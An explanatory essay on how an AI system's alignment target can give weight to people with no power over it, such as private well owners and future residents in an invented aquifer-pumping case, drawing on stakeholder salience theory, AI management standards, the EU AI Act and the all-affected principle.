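# How an AI system's alignment target can include people who have no power over it

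## Why people without power are neglected

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with a chosen set of aims, called the alignment target. The target can be a user's instructions, people's interests, or a written set of principles, and commercial developers generally mix them. The choice matters more now than when chatbots only answered questions, because AI agents work for hours or days without a person approving each step, and the target determines many small decisions that nobody looks at.

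A principal is a party whose instructions the system follows and on whose behalf it acts. A commercial system usually has several: the developer that trained the model, the company that builds it into a product, and the user who types the request. A third party is anyone the system's actions help or harm who is not a principal in that interaction. A person's role can change between interactions. A tenant who asks a chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord is a principal, but she is a third party when the landlord asks the same chatbot to help with a rent demand. Many third parties are non-users, people alive today who never use the system, and others are people who will live decades from now.

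Developers have obvious reasons to serve the people who pay them and use their products, but weaker reasons to consider everyone else. Management scholars have studied a similar problem since the 1990s, asking which of the many people a company affects get its managers' attention. Their best-known model predicts that managers will usually put claims from people with some power ahead of claims from people with none.

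### Instruction, weight and correction

Saying that one party "answers to" another can mean that it takes the other's instructions, that it gives weight to the other's interests, or that the other can correct it. These meanings can easily apply to different parties, but people confuse them because in an ordinary job all three often apply to the same boss. A school bus driver takes instructions from the bus company, which sets the route and timetable. She gives weight to the safety of a cyclist in front of her, who has no say over the route. The licensing authority can correct her, up to taking her off the road, but it does not tell her where to drive.

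An AI system can stand in the same three relations to different people. A user gives it instructions. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, and a regulator may be able to force a change without ever instructing it. A stranger named in a user's request can neither instruct the system nor change it. The system can still give weight to her interests by refusing to help the user stalk her, and she may never learn that it did.

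An alignment target can include people who have no power over the AI system by having the system give weight to their interests when it decides what to do. They don't need to give it instructions. But this protection is fragile, because they have no way to correct the system if it misunderstands what they need, or to reverse the change if its developer quietly reduces the weight given to their interests.

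### Preference training

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives it a great deal of knowledge and no settled way of behaving. Much of the behaviour comes from preference training, a later stage in which developers train the model towards answers that raters prefer. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt and a rater marks the better one. From a large number of these comparisons the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

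1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean that raters should be equally likely to choose either option, and a lead of two points means that they should choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the original model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever earns a high score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the raters are human, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. AI raters can also make the comparisons, commonly using a list of written principles, and some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

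The formula uses only the raters' comparisons. It has no separate term for people whom an answer would harm, so their interests count only as far as raters notice and care about them, or as far as the rating instructions tell raters to consider them. Those interests can still count for a lot. For example, raters do mark down answers that would help a user injure someone. This works less well for harm that builds up slowly and out of sight, because a rater comparing two pieces of text may not realize that one of them would lead to it.

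### An invented case: pumping from an aquifer

The following case is invented. A water company uses an AI agent to plan how it pumps from an aquifer, a layer of rock or sediment that holds water underground. The agent decides how much water to draw, from which boreholes and at what hours, and the company's operators have told it to meet demand at the lowest cost. The plan affects three groups:

- 100,000 customers, who get their water from the company;
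- 2,000 households nearby that draw on the same aquifer through private wells and are not customers;
- 100,000 people who will live in the area fifty years from now.

Pumping lowers the water level around a borehole. A shallow private well nearby can run dry while the company's deeper boreholes still work, so the company's cheapest plan may harm well owners on a few streets. If the company takes out more water each year than rain replaces, the level falls for everyone, and residents fifty years from now will have only what is left.

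None of the three groups in this invented case gives the agent instructions, so the customers are technically third parties too. But they have influence over the company because they pay it and complain in large numbers if the taps fail. A well owner receives no bill, has no contract, and may not know that the company uses an AI agent.

### What managers notice

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, by the management scholars Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), contains the model that best describes the well owners' position. The paper distinguishes who a firm's stakeholders are from whom its managers actually pay attention to. It calls the degree to which managers give priority to one stakeholder's claim over competing claims "salience".

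They began with R. Edward Freeman's 1984 definition of a stakeholder as any person or group who "can affect or is affected by" an organisation's achievement of its goals. All three groups in the invented water case fit this definition, and they would also count as "interested parties", a similarly broad term in international management standards. Other scholars had used much narrower definitions. A 1963 memo from the Stanford Research Institute counted only groups without whose support the organisation would cease to exist, which includes the customers but not the well households.

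Mitchell and colleagues chose the broad definition of a stakeholder to avoid excluding anyone arbitrarily at the start. They admitted that managers would find it bewildering to apply, since a company can affect almost anyone, so they sorted stakeholders by three attributes.

Power is the ability of one party to get another to do something it would not otherwise have done. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni divided power into three kinds by its source. Coercive power rests on force or restraint, utilitarian power on money and goods, and normative power on symbols such as prestige and public esteem.

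The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that what a party does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of the society around it. A party can have legitimacy without power, as a minority shareholder in a closely held company does. A corporate raider has power, but the managers he wants to replace don't see him as legitimate.

Urgency is the degree to which a claim calls for immediate attention. A claim is urgent only if it is both time-sensitive, meaning the stakeholder finds delay unacceptable, and critical, meaning it matters a great deal to the stakeholder. One thing that can make a claim critical is exposure, the importance to the stakeholder of whatever the firm has put at risk.

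The combinations give seven classes of stakeholder. A party with none of the attributes is a non-stakeholder, or at most a potential one.

| Class | Attributes | Predicted salience | Example from Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | Dismissed employees who could sue |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A soup kitchen that lives partly on company donations |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone picketer who blames a chemical firm for the end of the world |
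| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Moderate | Owners and major creditors with seats on the board |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Moderate | Saboteurs and wildcat strikers |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Moderate | Residents and wildlife on a coast after an oil spill |
| Definitive | All three | High | Shareholders who forced out the heads of large US companies in 1993 |

The central proposition is that a stakeholder's salience rises with the number of attributes managers perceive in them. According to its three sub-propositions, salience will be low where managers perceive one attribute (1a), moderate where they perceive two (1b) and high where they perceive all three (1c).

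The reasoning behind 1a is that managers have limited time and energy, so they may do nothing about a party with only one attribute. Mitchell and colleagues add that managers may not even recognise that the party exists. They use older theories of the firm to explain why power matters so much. In these theories, managers attend to people who can reward or punish them and to people who control something the organisation needs.

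The propositions describe what managers do. Mitchell and colleagues state that the theory of salience does not argue that managers *should* attend to one class or another, although they call the sorting into classes normative because it identifies the parties that managers should have in view. Reading the table as a ranking of whose interests matter most would treat a prediction of neglect as a justification for it.

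Every proposition also contains the words "perceived by managers". The attributes are matters of social perception, they change over time, and a party can have one without knowing it. For example, the neighbours of a nuclear power station that is about to melt down have a very serious claim, but they will not press it if they are unaware of the danger. Managers can also be wrong about which stakeholders are important, and they give their attention to the ones they believe are.

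### The well owners and the future residents

In the invented water case, the customers are dominant stakeholders. They have utilitarian power because their payments keep the company going, and as paying households they have a legitimate claim to water. When the supply fails, that claim also becomes urgent, so they become definitive stakeholders and managers put them first.

The 2,000 well households have no power over the company, because they pay it nothing and it needs nothing from them. When a household's well is failing, most people would consider its complaint legitimate, and the complaint is urgent because the household has no other water supply. Having legitimacy and urgency without power makes these households dependent stakeholders, for whom the model predicts moderate salience.

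Even this may be too optimistic, because a falling water level has no effect at the kitchen tap until the well pump starts to draw air. Until then the owners, like the power station's neighbours, have a serious claim they do not know about. Since nobody perceives any urgency, the households drop into the discretionary class, and the model predicts low salience for them during the months when changing the pumping plan would be cheap.

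The residents fifty years from now are even worse off. They have no power over anyone today. They also lack urgency, because Mitchell and colleagues define it as requiring a stakeholder who finds delay unacceptable, and people who are not yet born cannot find anything unacceptable. The only attribute they can have is legitimacy, and only if managers perceive it. A manager who believes that a water company owes something to the town's future will class these residents as discretionary stakeholders, like the soup kitchen, and Mitchell and colleagues say that absolutely no pressure compels managers to engage with that class. If a manager has never thought about the town's future, these residents will not appear to have even legitimacy.

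A group's size does not directly affect how the model ranks it. In the invented case, future residents outnumber well households fifty to one, and the model still ranks the future residents lower. A large group may gain power from its size if it can vote or boycott, but the future residents can do neither.

The salience model is a theory about busy people, so it applies to the people around an AI agent rather than to the agent itself, which does not ignore a well owner for lack of time. Company managers write the agent's instructions and decide what data it receives. If they do not have the well households in mind, the agent may get no readings from private wells. Developers decide whose interests go into the alignment target, and they too have customers who can leave and regulators who can fine them. Preference training has a similar effect, because the approval that shapes the AI comes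 from raters and not from the people its plans affect. This is reasoning by analogy, since the tests of the salience model concern human managers.

### Two routes to attention

Dependent stakeholders sometimes get what they need. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska in 1989. The people who lived along the sound had urgent and legitimate claims on Exxon, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that the marine mammals, the birds and the natural environment itself did too. None of them had much power to enforce these claims. Alaska's state government and the courts then took up the claims, and their backing moved the residents from the dependent class to the definitive one.

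The paper describes two ways a party without power can have its claim met. A more powerful stakeholder can act as its advocate or guardian, as Alaska did, or the firm's managers can voluntarily act on their own values.

A group without power can gain it with the help of guardians. Mitchell and colleagues trace the African National Congress through four of their stakeholder classes. By their account, the ANC began under apartheid as a demanding stakeholder of the companies operating in South Africa, with an urgent claim, no power, and no legitimacy in the eyes of the country's rulers. It became a dangerous stakeholder when it used coercion, and a dependent one when it gave up coercion and won legitimacy abroad. Investors then took up its cause, the disinvestment movement followed, and the ANC became a definitive stakeholder. But the ANC could speak, organise and change its tactics. Well owners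 could do some of that once they knew what was happening to their water, but future residents can do none of it, so a guardian would have to come forward without their asking.

An alignment target resembles the route through managers' values because it puts concern for outsiders in the decision-maker itself. That concern can then affect decisions even when nobody speaks up for the outsiders. If the target of the agent in the invented water case includes the interests of everyone who draws on the aquifer, the agent has a reason to spread its pumping over more boreholes even though no well owner has complained. It can apply that reason to every plan it draws up, including those made without public scrutiny.

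A manager brings her conscience to the job from elsewhere, but somebody at a company has to write an AI's alignment target, and that person's attention is subject to the same pulls as any other manager's. The salience problem therefore arises earlier, when a developer decides whose interests to include, and somebody still has to remember the well owners at that point. This may well be an improvement, because a small number of people make the decision in advance, with time to think, and outsiders can read the result if the developer publishes it.

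### How the model has fared in tests

*Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) counted more than 12,600 citations of the model by March 2019. In *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (2018), Wood, Mitchell and colleagues trace the influence of their own model. Most scholars who cite the model have used it to describe stakeholders, however, and far fewer have tested whether it is true.

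Two of its three authors took part in the first direct test. Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999), in *Who matters to CEOs?*, gathered data from the chief executives of 80 large US firms and found strong support for the link between the attributes and salience. The sport-management scholar Milena Parent describes some of the survey's weaknesses in a doctoral thesis, Parent (2005), *Large-Scale Sporting Events*. The researchers gave the executives a ready-made list of generic stakeholders and asked them to think only about the most recent month. The executives also rated nearly everyone highly. Average salience was 6.3 for shareholders, 6.4 for employees and 6.6 for customers, so the executives barely ranked one of these groups above another. A ready-made list also can't show whom the executives would have forgotten, which matters for studying outsiders.

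Mitchell and colleagues had suggested that a manager's values would alter how strongly the attributes translate into attention. As Parent reports, the survey found no such effect for the values of chief executives. If that holds generally, it is discouraging, because it suggests that well-meaning managers rank claims much as other managers do. But the survey covered stakeholders on a generic list over a single month, and values might still increase attention to all stakeholders without changing how much the attributes matter. An alignment target can also be far more specific than a chief executive's general outlook, since it can name the people with private wells.

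Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the survey with small-business managers. Their results were similar to the original survey's in some ways and different in others.

Parent took a different approach that is more revealing here. She studied the committees that organised two sporting events in Canada, the 1999 Pan American Games and the 2001 Jeux de la Francophonie, an event for French-speaking countries. In 22 interviews, managers at three levels of seniority named their own stakeholders and ranked them by importance. Parent then coded each stakeholder for power, legitimacy and urgency from what the manager had said, which gave her 115 manager-stakeholder pairs.

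The number of attributes and the rank correlated at −0.61, which is the direction the model predicts, since the most important stakeholder has rank 1. The correlation was strongest among top managers, at −0.77, and weakest at the lowest level, at −0.51. In a regression that also accounted for seniority, each additional attribute was associated with a position about two places higher in the ranking. The exact figures may be unreliable because the attributes and the ranks came from the same interviews, so a manager who talked warmly and at length about the federal government would tend to raise it on both measures. The interviews were also retrospective, and Parent notes that people may find it hard to recall how urgent something once was.

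In 98 of the 115 pairs from the interviews, the manager saw the stakeholder as definitive at some point in the committee's life. Dependent stakeholders hardly appeared. One manager in the Francophonie committee described the visiting delegations as moving between the definitive and dependent classes, and none of the 82 pairs from the Pan American Games included a dependent stakeholder. The published version of the study, Parent and Deephouse (2007), *A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers*, reports that most stakeholders were definitive, dominant or dormant, all of which are types with power, and that the other five types were rare.

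Managers may have overlooked dependent stakeholders when asked for a list. Parent leans toward this explanation and concludes that a stakeholder usually needs power for managers to identify it at all. The games may instead have had few dependent stakeholders, but that is hard to believe of events that take over parts of a city for weeks, where residents could easily have a legitimate and pressing complaint and nobody to take it up. If Parent is right, the original model overstates the salience of people without power. It gives a dependent stakeholder moderate salience, the same as a dominant one, but in practice the dependent one may never reach the list of stakeholders that managers rank. Her data cannot settle the point, because she did not compare the managers' answers with an independent list of everyone the games affected.

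Top managers typically named the most stakeholders, but even they missed some. A developer that asks only its executives whom a system affects will therefore get an incomplete list.

The study closest to the invented water case is Harvey and Schaefer's from 2001, which Parent summarises. They interviewed 60 people at six recently privatised water and electricity utilities in the United Kingdom about stakeholders on environmental matters. The government as lawmaker, the environmental regulator and the industry regulators came out as definitive stakeholders, and shareholders and owners as dominant ones. The utilities' managers saw customers and the public as highly legitimate and rather powerful, though indirectly. On Parent's reading, this study contained no dependent stakeholders either.

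Researchers disagree about which attribute most affects salience. Agle and colleagues considered urgency the best predictor, while Parent and Deephouse ranked power first, urgency second and legitimacy last. The thesis shows that the evidence for that order is thin, because one manager ranked power above urgency and four ranked urgency above legitimacy. Still, none of these researchers ranks legitimacy first, and it is the only attribute that future residents can have.

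The wider literature mostly supports the central proposition. Khurram and colleagues reviewed 57 articles, 13 of which tested the model at a single point in time, and the large majority of those 13 found that the attributes and salience are associated. One study in the review found that firms cooperate more with stakeholders who have power and legitimacy, but communicate with those who have urgency. For example, a well owner whose well has run dry might get a prompt letter while the pumping continues.

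The model depends on what managers perceive, but according to the review, research on managers who *mis*perceive their stakeholders is "virtually non-existent". So there is decent evidence about how managers rank the people they have noticed, but very little about the people they have overlooked.

### An objection about urgency and legitimacy

Other scholars accept the general approach but think Mitchell and colleagues chose or defined the attributes badly. Neville, Bell and Whitwell (2011) make the most developed criticism, and Khurram and colleagues set out its main steps.

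Neville and his co-authors hold that urgency is irrelevant to who is a stakeholder, although it makes the model dynamic, since a claim can become pressing overnight. The lone picketer outside the chemical firm has only urgency, and it does seem odd to say that his impatience alone makes him one of the firm's stakeholders. This need not contradict the survey of chief executives, because urgency could be a good predictor of which stakeholder a manager deals with first without helping to determine who is a stakeholder.

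The other part concerns legitimacy. Suchman, whose definition the model borrows, distinguished three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the benefits a party offers, moral legitimacy from a judgement that something is right, and cognitive legitimacy from how readily people accept something without thinking about it. Neville and his co-authors would keep only the moral kind. A firm grants a stakeholder pragmatic legitimacy because it depends on what the stakeholder supplies, so pragmatic legitimacy is the same thing as utilitarian power. If legitimacy includes it, a rich customer's money counts twice, once as power and once as legitimacy. They drop the cognitive kind because it concerns how much thought a judgement takes, not how people arrive at it.

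The revision changes the invented water case considerably. Well households have a moral claim to keep drawing water even before any well fails, so under the revised model they are stakeholders from the day the company starts to pump, whether or not anyone is alarmed yet. Future residents gain even more, because dependence and money can no longer inflate other groups' standing on the attribute that future residents might have. They ranked low in the original model largely because their claim lacked urgency, which no longer determines who counts as a stakeholder.

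But redefining the attributes does not change how managers behave. If power determines whom managers pay attention to, as Parent's interviews suggest, they will neglect the well owners just as much under a clearer concept of legitimacy. The revision is more useful for judging whose claims are good, and so what an alignment target should contain, than for predicting which claims a company will consider. A critic could add that moral legitimacy is the attribute people disagree about most. The company's managers may sincerely believe that groundwater belongs to whoever pumps it, and the model provides no way to show that they are wrong.

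Neville and his co-authors also object to treating the attributes as simply present or absent, which Mitchell and colleagues had conceded in 1997 was a simplification. Two thousand households have a little power, and it can grow. One of them may include a journalist or a lawyer, and together they could hire an engineer to measure the water level. People who do not exist yet would have no power even if it were measured by degree.

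In the original definition, a matter is urgent only if some stakeholder finds delay unacceptable, which rules out anyone who is absent. Eesley and Lenox, in a 2006 article that the review covers, separate the stakeholder from the claim and argue that urgency belongs to the claim. An absent person's claim can then be urgent, and one can judge whether it is from facts about the aquifer. Suppose the aquifer in the invented case would take two centuries to refill. Then the claim of the people who will live there in fifty years is urgent now, because each year of heavy pumping removes water that nobody can put back in time for them.

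## Listing everyone the system affects

Whoever writes an alignment target must know the well owners exist to include them, so the first step is to list everyone the system affects. Several standards, guides and laws now call for organisations to make a similar list. Some of them make it easier than others to leave out a group without power.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, is the main international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work on AI, not for how any particular model should behave. Organisations adopt it voluntarily. The European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged in March 2026, and its members in 34 countries had until September 2026 to make it a national standard.

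The standard starts with a broad definition of an interested party. Clause 3.2 covers any person or organisation that is affected by a decision or activity, believes it is affected, or can influence the outcome. An affected party needs neither a contract nor influence to qualify. In the invented water case, a household counts once the pumping can lower the water in its well, even if nobody there knows about it. A neighbour who wrongly blames the company for a dry well also counts.

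Clause 4.2 narrows this down by requiring the organisation to determine which interested parties are relevant to its AI management system, what relevant requirements those parties have, and which of the requirements it will address. The organisation makes all three decisions itself, and the clause contains no test of relevance, so a company could decide at the outset that the well owners are not relevant.

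The standard's definition of a requirement can also leave out people the system affects. A requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. A well owner who has never heard of the AI agent has stated nothing, and there may be no custom between her and the company. Unless the law protects private wells, nothing is obligatory either. The company can therefore accept that she is a relevant interested party and still conclude that she has no requirements. If she does have one, the company may decide not to address it. Clause 4.2 does not itself call for a written record of these decisions.

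The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 is another chance to include the well owners. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The definition doesn't mention relevance or requirements, so the assessment should cover a group left out under clause 4.2 if the system affects it.

But the organisation identifies the impacts itself, and a company that has no readings from private wells may honestly find no impact on them. If it does find one, it uses its own criteria to judge which risks are acceptable, and it could accept a few dry wells. That decision would at least leave a record that someone could challenge.

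### Whether a "person" can be someone not yet born

The standard does not define "person", so it is unclear whether the 100,000 future residents in the invented case belong on the organisation's list. A narrow reading includes only people who exist when the organisation draws up the list, while a wide reading also includes people whom the decision will affect once they exist.

The wide reading fits ordinary speech better. If an electrician wires a school badly and a fire injures a six-year-old ten years later, nobody would excuse him because the child had not been born when he did the work. The definition also joins its conditions with "or", so people who cannot yet perceive anything can still qualify by being affected. But the text doesn't settle the matter, so an auditor could hardly insist on this reading.

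Even on the wide reading, the definition of a requirement covers future residents only through legal obligations, such as a limit on pumping in the company's licence, because they have stated nothing and have no customs with the company. The impact assessment is more promising because it covers "societies". A town outlasts its residents, so depleting its water supply affects the town whoever lives there. The standard also makes every organisation determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, so a water company has to consider, at least briefly, conditions some decades away.

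### Impact assessments under other frameworks

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on carrying out the assessment. It covers individuals and societies that an AI system and its foreseeable applications can affect. The documentation has separate headings for directly affected parties and other relevant parties, and it covers unintended uses, system failures and foreseeable misuse as well as normal operation, which makes it harder to forget outsiders. However, the section on interested parties comes before the section on impacts, so a team that fills in the headings in order will name the people it already knows before it has worked out how the system affects anyone.

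The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary, and it has the clearest description of non-users. Its category of "affected individuals and communities" includes everyone an AI system affects directly or indirectly, whether or not they interact with it. Organisations that follow the framework describe the system's impacts on individuals, groups, communities and society, and collect feedback from people outside the team that built it. The category easily covers the well owners, but NIST cannot make a company apply it to them.

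Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they deploy it. The assessment must name the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect. The law firm Freshfields writes in *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* that this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

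Article 27 would almost certainly not apply to the invented case if the water company were in the EU, even though the company provides a public service. The article exempts AI systems that work as safety components in critical infrastructure, and Freshfields lists the supply of water among the examples. If the pumping agent is a safety component, it is therefore high-risk but exempt from this assessment.

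If the agent is not a safety component, it is probably not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation and service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that only looks for the cheapest pumping plan fits that exclusion well. Whether or not the agent is a safety component, the company has no duty under Article 27 to ask about private wells.

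The amendment also postponed the duties for this kind of high-risk system, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new date as 2 December 2027 in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so nobody has to carry out an Article 27 assessment until then. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law opposed the delay and warns in *AI Omnibus* that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market in the meantime.

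A smaller change, which may matter more for the quality of the lists, lets organisations refer in their rights assessment to relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. This avoids duplicated work, but data protection assessments start from the processing of personal data. The pumping agent may hold no data about the well owners, so a team that relies heavily on the earlier assessment could leave out people like them whom the system harms.

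The legal scholar Gill-Pedro argues that public authorities can choose to carry out a broader or deeper assessment than Article 27 requires. On this view, that choice falls outside the scope of EU law, so AI providers could not use internal market rules to challenge it. A publicly owned water company could then assess its pumping agent even if Article 27 does not require it to.

### A procedure that starts from effects

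Organisations usually draw up a list of interested parties from the relationships they have, such as customers, suppliers, staff and regulators. Given what the salience model predicts about managers' attention, this is the method most likely to miss people without power. It is safer to begin with what the system does:

1. List the actions the system can take, including those it takes through other software, and the cases in which it could act but doesn't.
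2. Trace each action to its consequences, and then to the consequences of those, until the effect is too small to matter or too uncertain to follow. Write down which of these was the reason for stopping.
3. Name the people who bear each consequence, by where and when they live and what they depend on.
4. Compare the result with the organisation's existing list of contacts, and add anyone that either list has missed.
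5. Record everyone left out, with the reason, the evidence, the name of whoever decided, and a date for looking at the decision again.

At the third step, it helps to note what part each group plays. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas et al. (2025) sort stakeholders by whether they make decisions about a risk, benefit from it or are exposed to it, and one person can fit several of these categories. Douglas et al. pay particular attention to people who are harmed by a decision about an AI system and had no say in it. A group that is exposed to a risk but neither makes decisions about it nor benefits from it deserves a second look before anyone removes it from the list.

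The list should also include the people whose work and data went into the system, who would be left out if the list covered only effects from deployment onward. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes three types of people who both influence AI systems and are influenced by them, including reluctant data contributors.

The list also needs an owner who will remain after the project ends. Miller (2022), in *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects*, points out that a project is a temporary organisation, but many of its outcomes appear months or years after it ends. If the project team owns the list, nobody may be responsible for it when a later harm appears, such as a well running dry.

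No procedure can trace an effect through a mechanism that nobody understands yet. Engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s could have followed every step above and still missed the damage to the ozone layer, because chemists didn't discover the connection until 1974. This is a good reason to set a review date for each exclusion and to treat an unexpected complaint as evidence that the tracing stopped too early.

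### Adding vulnerability and harm to the criteria

Tracing a system's effects can produce a long list of people, and a team with limited time has to decide whom to look at most closely. Two groups of researchers have adapted the salience model to guide that decision in ways that help people without power.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, writes guides for public bodies that use AI. One of these, *AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), defines salience as the degree to which a stakeholder meets any of three conditions: having legitimate interests, rights or vulnerabilities that the project could affect; being able to influence the project; or having claims that demand urgent attention. Meeting one condition is enough, so a group can qualify on vulnerability alone. Mitchell and colleagues used salience to describe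 whom managers notice, but the guide uses it for whom project teams should notice.

In the guide, Leslie and colleagues ask teams to consider the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects, such as age, disability and race, and then any other circumstances that could make someone vulnerable to the project. A household that depends on a shallow well would fall only into the second, open-ended category. They also ask team members to consider how their own backgrounds affect their ability to identify the people concerned. This could help in the water case, since engineers who have always had mains water may not think of wells. The interests that a team should reflect on also include those of future generations.

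The Turing definition still counts influence, and it gives no rule for comparing an influential group with a vulnerable one. A team could correctly record both the water regulator and the well owners as salient and then spend all its time with the regulator. The guide also has teams identify stakeholders before they examine the impacts, so it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42005. To address this, it has teams return to the stakeholder analysis each time they assess the system's impacts.

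In a 2022 paper on AI projects, Gloria Miller, who studies project management, added harm as a fourth criterion alongside power, legitimacy and urgency. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes this criterion as how badly the project can affect a stakeholder's interests. Miller's categories of harm include bodily injury, surveillance, psychological harm, loss of privacy or a job, and damage to trust, reputation or the environment.

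The extra criterion, harm, changes who counts as important in the invented water case. On Jauhar and colleagues' reading of the original model, a stakeholder is important if it has two or more attributes. Future residents had at most legitimacy, and so did well owners who hadn't yet noticed the falling water. Harm gives both groups a second attribute, even if they have no power and aren't alarmed. Power is still one of the attributes, but a group can now qualify more easily without it.

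Harm is also easier to check than legitimacy, because it depends partly on facts about the aquifer. But someone still has to find those facts, and project teams don't always look. Miller notes that most research on project stakeholders treats them only as beneficiaries and does not consider what the project does to them. Her later paper maps 16 kinds of project actor to 22 groups they should answer to, but she calls the model conceptual and has not tested it on real projects. So there is no direct evidence yet that teams who use these criteria find people other teams miss.

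### How far the list should go

Political philosophers have a similar problem when they ask who should have a vote in a decision. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests the decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* defends the principle and shows that it includes far more people than most of its supporters expect.

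Goodin argued that a principle letting affected people take part in a decision has to cover everyone whom the decision *might* affect. If it covered only the people actually affected, nobody would know who they were until the decision was made, and the decision may depend on who takes part. The people a decision might affect include those who would have gained from an option that lost, or from one that never reached the agenda, since setting the agenda is a decision too. Almost any decision could then affect almost anyone. For example, the company in the invented case could pipe its water to a town in drought two hundred kilometres away, so the people there have an interest in its decision not to.

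Goodin largely accepted that, in principle, nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. Because this is impractical, he also considered limiting what governments may do to outsiders and compensating the outsiders they harm. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey replied in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Others would include only people whose basic interests or rights are at risk. This keeps the group small, but someone has to decide which interests are basic, and that could easily be the same people who overlooked the well owners.

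A more fundamental objection is that being affected may not entitle a person to a say. In 1974, Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband greatly affects all four men, but none of them should get a vote on it. He seems right about the vote, but she should still consider the men's feelings and be kind to those she turns down.

This distinction makes the all-affected principle much easier to accept as a guide to an alignment target. Being on the list gives people's interests some weight in what the system does, but it doesn't give them a vote or a veto. The list can also group people by effect, so a single line can cover everyone whom the system's carbon emissions harm, even if that is eight billion people. Goodin's problem with the agenda becomes smaller too, because an AI agent has a limited set of actions. The pumping agent can't build a pipeline,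 so its target doesn't need to include the distant town, which matters instead to the people who decide what the company builds.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which only people who are subject to a decision, usually because they must obey it, should have a say. It gives a shorter list and explains why citizens should vote on the laws that bind them. But it would be a poor way to list the people an AI system affects. It would leave out the well owners and the people who will be born in thirty years, because the pumping agent gives neither group orders. The principle also doesn't always keep the list short. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a country's border laws coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a say in them too.

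The all-subjected principle is more useful for deciding who should be able to contest what a system does. Someone whose bail or welfare payments depend on an AI system's decision is subject to it, unlike a distant bystander, and has a stronger claim to challenge it. The all-affected principle is better for making the list itself, because leaving out someone the system harms is usually a worse mistake than including someone it hardly affects.

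### Listing the affected in the water case

The table traces the pumping agent's decisions to the people they affect. The case and all the findings in the table are invented.

| Decision | Consequence | Who bears it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount each day | Taps run or fail | 100,000 customers | Listed |
| Choice of boreholes | Shallow wells nearby run dry | 2,000 well households | Listed |
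| Amount each year | Water level falls for decades | Well households and 100,000 future residents | Listed |
| Amount each year | Less groundwater reaches a stream | Farmers and anglers downstream | Left out: a survey found a layer of clay between the aquifer and the stream |
| Hours of pumping | Slightly more demand for electricity at night | Everyone on the grid | Left out: too small to trace to anyone |

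The company's customer database would have supplied only the first group. Describing people by what they depend on also corrects the easy mistake of listing a well's owner instead of the people who use it. A public register of wells might give the owners' names, but some owners will rent out their houses, and their tenants will have no water when the pump fails.

The reasons for leaving people out are specific enough for someone else to check. If a later survey finds a gap in the clay, the farmers and anglers go back on the list. If the only reason given were "not relevant", no new fact could show that it was wrong.

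The company must also decide how large an effect has to be to count. Suppose its engineers predict that the water level will fall by 1.5 metres at one kilometre from a borehole and by 10 centimetres at two kilometres. Of the 2,000 households, 900 live within one kilometre and the other 1,100 live between one and two kilometres away. If the company counts only falls of 1.5 metres or more, it leaves out those 1,100 households.

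The same fall in the water level also harms some households more than others, so a single cut-off is the wrong test. A household with one metre of water above its pump loses its supply when the level drops by 1.5 metres, while one with a deep well may not notice a three-metre drop. The company should therefore list all 2,000 households until it knows how deep their wells are, and then remove those with enough water above their pumps.

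The list also needs a cut-off in time. The invented case covers only the next fifty years to keep the numbers simple, but an aquifer that takes two centuries to refill will still be low for people living a hundred years from now. If the company stops at fifty years, it should record the later residents as people it left out.

### Signs of a poor list

An auditor can learn a lot by asking how each group came to be on the list. If every entry is a contract holder, a registered user or a regulator, the organisation has probably listed only the groups it already deals with. A list that contains only beneficiaries is also suspicious, because a system that makes thousands of decisions a year probably disadvantages someone.

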